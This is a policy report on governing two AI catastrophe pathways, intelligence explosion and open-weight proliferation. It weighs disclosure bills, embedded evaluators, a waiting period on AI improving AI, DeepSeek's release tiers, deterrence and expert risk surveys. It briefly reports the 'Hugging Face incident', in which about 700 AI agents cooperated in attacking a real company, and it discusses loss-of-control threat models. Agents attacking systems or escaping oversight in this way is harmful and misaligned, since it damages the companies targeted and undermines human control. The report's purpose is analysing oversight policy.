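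Disclosure could speed up AI research, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's assessment. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories in America and China probably know most of the general technical figures already. Both arguments can be right about different kinds of information. A rival learns little from hearing that a company's algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, but could learn a lot from a description of how the company did it.

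Two bills in Congress would make some reporting compulsory. The FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026 and has three duties that concern models used inside a company:

- The developer's public safety framework must explain how the developer reviews risk assessments when it decides to use a model internally.
- The developer must regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
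- The developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would also cover internal models that can speed up or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues describe both as current bills. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still outlining what a federal law on frontier AI might contain.

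The FRONTIER Act's three duties would help officials notice an intelligence explosion, but they wouldn't slow one down. They would do less about proliferation. A developer could meet all three and still publish the weights of a dangerous model. After publication, the developer would often be unable to learn about incidents it was supposed to report.

### Outside evaluators

The value of a company's risk report depends on how candid the company is willing to be. thezvi doubts that a law could specify these reports tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming them, and points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own.

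One remedy is to put outsiders inside the company. GovAI compares this with how American regulators supervise nuclear plants and banks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. Amodei now wants the law to require such access at every frontier company. thezvi thinks the promise has already weakened in practice, because the laboratories let evaluators in but withhold some intellectual property. METR's experience supports this, since Anthropic withheld some items and redacted the report.

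One team of evaluators could help with both risks by checking how much research AI does, whether a weapons test was run honestly, and how well the company protects its weights. But each evaluator with an employee's access is one more person whom a spy could recruit or hack, so better oversight slightly weakens security.

Amodei would go further and let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to keep new competitors out. Amodei's proposal partly answers this second complaint by covering only frontier companies, though a small company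 that reached the frontier would face the full burden. The first complaint is harder to answer, and GovAI, which favours government action, also warns that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In September, Amodei (2026) first argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

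In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to hold back models whose abilities outrun their safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no thresholds for the last element and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

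The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a developer could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" for safety research, but not to make later frontier models more capable. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The developer would continue its research with the previous model during the wait. How much this disadvantages the developer depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how many times more efficient the newest model would be than the one the developer could use for research, if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace (author's arithmetic).

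| Waiting period | At today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 21 times |
| 90 days | 1.6 times | 95 times |

A waiting period therefore holds back little progress now but would hold back much more during an intelligence explosion, when slowing down would be most useful. The last column is hypothetical, because a developer held back that far would probably never reach ten times today's pace. In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum generation time. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year.

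A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps and claiming that none of them was "significantly" more capable than the last. The rule would work only if an agency measured the total improvement since the last model that had completed its wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for itself. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company may lengthen the wait later. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident caused the delay and that it will continue if he isn't satisfied in January. The company has used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general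 release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Two groups have estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports separate runs of the same group's model, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

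| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
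| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The later milestones slip by more than one wait because each late model delays its successors. They don't slip much further because the previous model is only slightly worse than the delayed one. The training delay barely matters in these estimates, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind these estimates somewhat understates that delay, and calls the estimates for the 60 to 90-day wait highly uncertain. The estimates for that wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous.

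On these figures, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of the extra year Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland supports the wait but thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China was determined to race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

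The delay is also hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-offering document on 26 October. The author accepts that the schedule probably did move, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

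Another weakness of the 14-day rule is that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The boundary is unclear even to an honest company, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. An embedded evaluator could check doubtful cases, but only with enough access to see the work.

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The risk of falling behind is a good reason to put a waiting period into law. But an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company. It would also restrict only how developers use a model in research, so they could still publish its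 weights on the first day of the wait.

### Conditions on publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, whose models are among the most widely used open-weight models, set conditions for future releases. It sorts each new model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These details come from TechNode and from 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

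| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence that the model is safely below DeepSeek's red lines, and committee approval |

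DeepSeek tests its downloadable weights separately from its online service and without the filters that run on its servers. This is the right test, because it matches what an attacker would download.

However, the tiers are relative. Whenever any developer publishes a more capable model, the upper limit of L1 rises, and DeepSeek can publish more capable models with only the usual assessment. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than the new one would count as L1 even if the new one was dangerous. Fixed red lines would prevent this if they were strict enough and the usual assessment caught every breach. DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself, through an ethics committee of at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal and product. The committee brings in outside experts only when it thinks them necessary. 刘 doubts that such promises will always be kept when they conflict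 with commercial interests.

The policy does little about an intelligence explosion. Loss of control is on DeepSeek's list, but a condition on publishing weights doesn't restrict how the company uses a model in its own research.

Another approach is to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot removed data about hacking when it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Putting the skill back takes more expertise and computing power than removing refusals.

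Defenders also lose the skill. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove all of it without making the product worse. Work on dangerous viruses overlaps less with what most customers want, so removing that skill might harm the product less. The method can't do much about automated AI research, which depends on the programming and mathematical skills that make a model worth using.

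Governments could also take the decision about whether to release weights away from developers. China drafted new export controls in October 2026. Export controls would be awkward to apply to open weights, because an exporter normally applies for a licence to send something to a known buyer, while publishing weights makes them available to everyone at once. A government would have to exempt open release, which would leave open weights uncontrolled, or require a licence for it, which would in effect ban open release of the models concerned. A Chinese ban might reduce proliferation, but it would also keep the most capable Chinese models in the hands of Chinese companies and their government.

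### Protecting DNA supplies and closed weights

Gene synthesis screening, which AI leaders asked for in their June letter, works at a later stage of an attack. DNA suppliers check each order against a list of sequences from known dangerous organisms, and this screening still helps after a dangerous model has become public.

Screening has gaps. A buyer could split an order between suppliers, or make short pieces of DNA on their own machine. AI might also design a sequence that works like a dangerous one without closely resembling anything on the list. Screening doesn't slow AI research, but it would help if an intelligence explosion produced biological abilities before society had defences against them. GovAI recommends paying for better medical treatments and vaccines for the same reason.

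Few measures address both risks as directly as securing a closed model's weights, since a thief could use them to automate AI research or put them online. Anthropic said in its share-offering document that it was delaying training to protect weights from theft.

Even perfect security would not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This requires only ordinary customer access. Amodei wants action against both theft and unauthorised distillation, as well as limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He presents these measures partly as a way to slow down without losing America's lead.

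### When withholding delays the wrong people

People who want to keep a model closed usually assume that this delays attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines when that is true, dividing the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or find a foreign substitute. Defenders are spread across many organisations, which often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers have few resources, and their numbers grow when access is easy.

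The model gives sophisticated attackers and defenders each a rate, λ, at which they find an adequate substitute for the withheld model. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model helps only people who don't already have something as good. If its usefulness to them is q, publication adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at time t.

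In Commey's baseline, λ, the yearly rate at which a group obtains a substitute for a withheld model, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute (author's arithmetic). If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to defence than to attack. Withholding it gives attackers an advantage over defenders whenever attackers obtain substitutes faster.

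The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With λ at 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders after a year. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

A higher λ for attackers isn't enough to justify publication, because opportunistic attackers may have almost no way to find a substitute and so would gain nearly the full benefit. The weights also can't be recalled, which Commey counts separately against publication. The paper compares four policies by their overall welfare score (higher is better), then repeats the comparison with 2,048 combinations of inputs.

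| Policy | Score in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, the public later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, and they aren't the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of the combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. All the baseline inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so the paper is more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

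Those facts differ between hacking and biology. In hacking, many of the most dangerous attackers are states with other ways to get a capable model, and the defenders include thousands of small organisations, so withholding a model could easily hurt defenders more than attackers. In biology, the rogue actor of the proliferation story is closer to Commey's opportunistic attacker, who has no substitute for the withheld model. A developer could also supply the model privately to vaccine makers and the other main defenders. The case for withholding is therefore much stronger in biology, at least until someone else publishes a comparable model. One company's restraint then achieves much less, because the rogue actor can use the published model instead.

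Giving defenders early access is the best policy in the baseline, but it works only if they finish preparing before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time. In biology, even a fast vaccine programme might need a year. If attackers found a substitute after six months on average, defenders would be ready first only about a third of the time, however long the developer waited before publishing (author's arithmetic from Commey's formula).

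### Closed models and concentrated power

If a government forbids the publication of powerful models, the few companies that can train them become the only source. They set the prices and rules for everyone else, and they can withdraw access. This control makes misuse easier to detect, but it also makes it easier for a state or company to gain unchecked power, which is one of the routes from an intelligence explosion to catastrophe.

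Publishing weights would do less about this than its supporters often hope. A model's power depends partly on how many copies its owner can run, and the leading companies have most of the chips. Open-weight models also lag behind, and at ten times today's pace of progress, a four-month lag would leave open-weight software nearly 500 times less efficient than the leader's (author's arithmetic). Open models are useful protection against high prices and dependence on one supplier, but probably weak protection against a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

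Other measures could limit that power without giving attackers the weights. GovAI suggests requiring AI systems used by governments to follow the law, publishing key information about those systems, and giving citizens access to AI that can help them detect and contest abuses. Reports and outside evaluators would also make it harder for a company to hide what it had built. But all these measures depend on institutions that a very powerful company or government might ignore.

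### Slowing the leaders

Rules that slow only the leading companies may reduce the time available to prepare for dangerous open-weight models. Suppose a closed model would reach a dangerous level of biological ability in January and an open-weight model would match it in July, giving everyone six months to prepare. If a law delayed only the leading companies, by four months, the closed model would arrive in May and the open-weight model would still arrive in July, leaving two months to prepare.

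The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers depended on the leaders. Distillation works only if there is a better model to copy, so slowing the leaders might slow the followers too. In the extreme case, the open-weight model would also arrive four months later, and the full six months of warning would remain. Anyone designing a slowdown would need to know how far this happens in practice. A waiting period may affect distillation less than a delay in release would, because it lets a developer sell a new model at once.

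Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is similar to the open-weight lag, recently estimated at two to eight months. The slowdown of one or two years that Amodei hoped for in September would be longer than American companies' usual lead over Chinese ones. Amodei wants chip controls to protect that lead, while Lifland would rather include China in the slowdown. Either could work in principle, but each makes the other harder, since China may be less willing to negotiate with a country that is trying to cut off its chip supply.

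### Open models that can do AI research

Releasing a model's weights spreads its ability to do AI research along with any knowledge of weapons it has. Once people can download a model good enough to automate that research, a waiting period for a few named companies no longer covers everyone who might start an intelligence explosion. A developer outside the law's definition of a frontier company could start using the downloaded model for AI research immediately.

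Even if models were openly released, automated AI research would still need a great many chips, and large data centres are easier to find than downloaded files. GovAI recommends closer oversight of data centres that run this research, including ways to pause a particular piece of work. A government that allowed open release would have to monitor chips more closely, because it could no longer rely on controlling the models.

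Some advocates of openness would welcome more research outside the largest companies, and safety research would benefit too. But few policies on publishing weights treat the ability to do AI research as a separate danger. Under DeepSeek's conditions, a model could be excellent at AI research and still stay in the lowest tier for all four risks.

### Deterrence and nonproliferation together

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes one plan for both risks. The plan relies on deterrence to stop states from racing to an intelligence explosion, and on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Its third part concerns economic and military competitiveness, including domestic chip production.

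The deterrence part of "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. If one state began a reckless project, others could sabotage it, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking its data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from starting such a project. Terrorists have no data centres to threaten, so the nonproliferation part is meant to deny them access to dangerous AI capabilities. Governments would keep track of advanced chips, developers would protect their weights from theft, and safeguards would block dangerous requests.

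This division makes sense, because deterrence can work on a government but usually not on a person planning his own death. The main objection is that deterrence requires states to see what their rivals are doing. A software-driven intelligence explosion could begin in an existing data centre, without new construction or unusual chip purchases. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's pace only roughly. A foreign spy agency would usually know less, so it might miss a real explosion until it was too late, or attack a data centre because of a false alarm.

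The two halves of the plan, deterrence and protecting the weights, also conflict with each other. Deterrence works only if rivals can get into a project well enough to watch and disrupt it, while good protection for the weights keeps intruders out. Security that stops a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency might satisfy both, though nobody can be sure of setting it at that level.

Open weights would also disrupt the plan. Once many states and groups could download a model capable of advanced AI research, there would be more projects to watch and fewer obvious targets. Reliable ways to check what a data centre is being used for would make deterrence safer and could support an agreement that made sabotage unnecessary. Fist and colleagues and GovAI both recommend developing these methods before governments need them.

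### Measures that serve both aims

Protecting closed weights is the most direct way to address both risks, and it makes sense even for someone who believes only one of the two stories. The main drawbacks are expense, slower work inside the company, and secrecy that hinders outside evaluators. Security measures should therefore include secure access for those evaluators.

Gene synthesis screening and medical preparations also help in both stories, because they reduce the damage from biological weapons wherever the ability to make them comes from. Governments can adopt these measures without deciding how fast AI should progress or whether weights should be public. But the measures do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control without using a biological weapon.

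Reports on internal models and incidents could help too, if they covered weapons abilities and security as well as automated research. The FRONTIER Act's duties could be a starting point. Officials would learn about a dangerous ability while the model was still closed, and would have months to warn hospitals, repair software or tighten DNA screening before an open-weight model had the same ability.

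Fist and colleagues suggest a form of slowdown that might reduce the conflict between the two aims. Governments would define the point at which automated research becomes too risky. Companies that passed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Some of those resources could go to defences against hacking and disease, so the slowdown would also help with proliferation. However, open-weight developers could still catch up in the meantime, and there is no agreement yet on where the threshold should be.

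## How far experts agree on the causal pathways

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be terrible. Experts agree less on whether either is likely enough to matter, and least on the steps that would lead to it. Most policies try to block those steps, so two people who are equally worried can still want different laws.

People at opposite ends of the debate often fear the same outcomes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, compared what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun called catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy thought nobody could guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. They disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for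 safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares how likely 24 AI risks are to cause a catastrophe. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

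For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21.0 percent chance. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to 12 percent. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, which is closer to the loss of control story, fell by 8 points to 9 percent.

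The estimated one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years is based on a broad definition of catastrophe. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would meet the $100 billion threshold even if it killed no one. The definition also treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, which values each life at only $100,000 (author's arithmetic). Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but for much worse events, such as 800 million deaths.

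The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some volunteered for the study, and all of them rated the risks they work on. Specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. In their ratings, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, still had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. This suggests that some experts chose the top of the scale too readily.

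MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent or more (this report's calculation). The full paper warns against combining the estimates this way, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts never estimated a combined probability. The categories also overlap, so one attack could count under two of them.

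The averages don't show how far the experts agreed. The 95 percent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, but this is the uncertainty in the average, and individual answers can be much further apart. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity, differing sharply on how likely catastrophe is. They also disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including dangerous capabilities and misalignment, than about risks such as cybercrime.

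The study did find consensus on some other questions. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, it defined consensus as at least 90 percent of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60 percent falling exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The study set no consensus threshold for severity.

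The experts also disagreed about which risks to prioritize. When each could name three main concerns from the full list, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6 percent chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given every risk 12.5 percent (author's arithmetic). Experts chose these two categories, the closest to this report's stories, more often than most others, but a majority left each one out of their top three.

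### What a shared probability can hide

Neither the intelligence explosion nor open-weight proliferation was one of the 24 risks that experts rated. "Dangerous capabilities" covers an AI's skill at deception, political strategy, hacking, weapons design and AI development, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned AI or a malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts rating the same risk may have imagined different causal pathways.

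Suppose two experts each put the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 20 percent. One attributes 18 percentage points to an attack on the banking system and two to an engineered epidemic, and the other does the reverse. A survey that asked only for the total would show them agreeing. But a DNA screening law that halved the risk of an epidemic would lower the first expert's total to 19 percent and the second's to 11, so they could reasonably disagree about whether the law was worth its cost.

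*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues against combining different routes to catastrophe into one equation. Misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition can make each other worse, but they may have different causes and need different safeguards. It also notes that evidence of a particular kind of failure in today's systems doesn't establish how likely extinction is. Similarly, the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can cooperate in an attack, but not how often such behaviour would lead to disaster.

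Experts can also agree on how to judge a risk without agreeing on its size. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report that found "high-level consensus" on judging greater openness by its marginal risk, though experts still disagreed about how large that risk was. This agreement is useful because researchers can see what to measure, but a government deciding whether to allow a release still needs to know how large the risk is.

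### Attempts to write the steps down

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to replace vague warnings with explicit steps. For each of six risks, the paper gives one example pathway from a hazard to an event to its consequences.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | A model with CBRN abilities | Someone releases a weapon | Mass injury and death |
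| Cyberattack | A model that can hack | Someone, or an AI, carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains, or conflict between states |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Damage to the environment |
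| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between states | Almost anything could be the trigger | War |

The weapons pathway is easier to describe than the intelligence explosion. In Chin's biological example, a malicious person uses a specialised biological design tool to help design, produce and release a pathogen. In the usual version of the proliferation story, the person uses a language model instead. Chin reports that researchers dispute how much language models add by themselves, and that combining them with biological design tools poses clearer risks.

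Chin's historical comparison also shows that the hardest step to settle is whether AI can make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory experience. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and purify the spores. Laboratory trials with beginners are designed to measure how far AI can replace that experience.

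The pathway for sudden loss of control is much less developed. Chin took it from a work of fiction, and observes that arguments for this scenario typically don't spell out the physical steps. They depend instead on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power. If both are true, a superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default.

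An argument can be sound without predicting every step, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing how. But someone designing safeguards needs to know which steps to block, and general claims about intelligence do little to identify them. Chin's example also starts with a superintelligent AI as the hazard, so it leaves out most of the earlier dispute over whether research can keep accelerating, including the compute bottleneck.

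Chin gives no probabilities and doesn't claim that the six examples are typical. The examples are most useful for finding places to intervene. If the danger is a superintelligent AI, nearly all the opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds it. Stopping development is less attractive if the danger is AI gradually displacing workers, because people want the abilities that cause the problem.

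### What safety frameworks assume

Company safety frameworks also depend on assumptions about how harm happens. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which covered only large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objected that several models could cause a disaster together even if each was safe alone, and that AI could contribute indirectly by provoking an arms race. Kasirzadeh asked companies to consult a wider range of experts on catastrophes and their causal pathways. Anthropic had admitted that "there remain disagreements about threat models".

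Some things have improved since then. Meta now says it starts with catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways to them. If a model appears to make one of its scenarios possible, Meta checks whether other barriers might still prevent the outcome. Stelling and colleagues welcomed parts of this approach but wanted the steps set out more precisely, with methods such as fault trees, which engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. They also wanted to know how Meta gets information from experts.

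The European Union asks developers, in its Code of Practice, to model how a risk could turn into harm. But *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found that the code lists four systemic risks and doesn't specify which model abilities lead to each one, so the paper's experts had to draw the connections themselves. Their pathway to loss of control included an AI's ability to copy or improve itself and to do AI research, but depended on the AI having goals that diverge from human ones. Another group of experts might reasonably have drawn the pathway differently.

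OpenAI's broader standard covers anything that "could contribute to" more than 50 deaths, which partly addresses the complaint about indirect causes. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, which strengthened the complaint about models acting together. Companies describe their pathways more explicitly than they did in 2024, but each still largely chooses its own.

### Why the camps diverge

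Some disagreements about the steps come from deeper ones about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, drew on workshops with more than 300 people for *Converging Risks* (2026), which sorts the debate into three views.

| | AI as a mirage | AI as a normal technology | AI as an autonomous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | People who sell, buy and promote AI | People and institutions that use AI | Developers and states at first, then perhaps AI systems themselves |
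| Closest comparisons | Cryptocurrency and earlier AI booms | Steam and electricity | Biological evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence, pandemics |
| Evidence it stresses | Misleading tests and selective demonstrations | Slow adoption and unreliable performance | Rapid progress on tests, and reasoning about how capable agents would behave |
| Main worries | Fraud, wasted investment and distracted governments | Overtrusted systems and new abilities for less skilled attackers | Loss of control and concentrated power |

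The weapons story fits two of these views, because a person can use AI to cause harm whether or not AI ever becomes an independent agent. The intelligence explosion story fits mainly the last view. This helps explain why people who dismiss talk of superintelligence may still support DNA screening.

The camps can also interpret the same event differently. Someone who thinks AI is a mirage might see the Hugging Face incident as a careless company with an overhyped product. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology might see a powerful tool in a badly designed system, and someone who expects autonomous AI might see an early failure of control. Another investigation might not resolve the disagreement, since each could accept the same facts but compare them with different historical precedents.

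Experts also disagree about how much evidence should be required before regulating. Some want to see harm, or at least clear signs of it, before accepting burdensome rules. Others think the worst risks could arrive before good evidence does, so they rely more on thought experiments and extrapolation from current trends. Waiting for evidence may leave no time to act, while an argument that doesn't depend on direct evidence is very hard to correct if it is wrong.

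The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, paid for the project, and the report looks at global risk mainly from the last two views. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that many people mix these views, for example by expecting AI to transform programming within two years but medicine only over several decades.

### Rival accounts of the danger

Kasirzadeh's main alternative to a single disaster is an accumulation of smaller harms, which would not require any one model to pass a dangerous threshold. Automation, false information and cyberattacks might each weaken society a little, until a shock that it could once have survived becomes a catastrophe. For example, a country whose people no longer trust health officials, and whose hospitals depend on a few vulnerable software suppliers, would cope badly with even a moderate epidemic.

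Chin compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010. Automated trading had spread through the American stock market over several years before interactions between trading programs helped erase almost $1 trillion of value within half an hour. The comparison is only partly convincing, because prices also recovered within that half-hour, and an accumulation of harms leads to catastrophe only if society loses the ability to recover.

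The account is hard to test because almost any harm could count as a contribution to a later collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that predicting long-term indirect effects is enormously complex. The account also gives regulators no single decision to prevent, though they could still measure parts of society's resilience, such as how long a hospital can work without its main computer system. The account is probably better as an addition to the two main stories than as a replacement, since a weakened society would be more vulnerable to the dangers they describe.

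In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they think AI could be as important as electricity, but that its effects will probably spread over decades. Electricity raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it, and companies and governments that change slowly also have to adopt AI. An AI system that passes a difficult test may still be too unreliable for everyday work.

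Slow adoption is a good reason not to expect the whole economy to change suddenly. It is a weaker argument against the first steps of an intelligence explosion, because an AI developer can use its own model immediately and already has people who know how to work with it. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that slow adoption elsewhere needn't hold back AI research. It may still limit the later effects outside the company.

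The normal technology view is more compatible with the weapons story than with the intelligence explosion. People who hold this view already expect AI to give less skilled people new abilities, and an attacker doesn't have to persuade a cautious institution to adopt the technology. But AI's unreliability could hinder attackers too.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal from November 2026 argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that plausible remedies are more readily available. The writers have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, and say they have no special expertise in AI. They think people and governments misusing powerful software is a far more obvious danger than AI with its own motives. They also object to treating human extinction as the standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of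 millions would be bad enough.

The essay is particularly good at criticising poorly specified pathways. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, but concluded that an AI might cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay objects that an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could presumably make more warheads too.

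The essay is less convincing when it calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to an AI that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The first case is more commonly called misuse. People do disagree about whose wishes an AI should follow, but a developer can still recognise that an agent attacking another company is doing something the developer didn't want. The essay also stresses that the well-known incidents happened during training or testing. That is a fair point about commercial products, but the attack on Hugging Face still reached a real company's systems.

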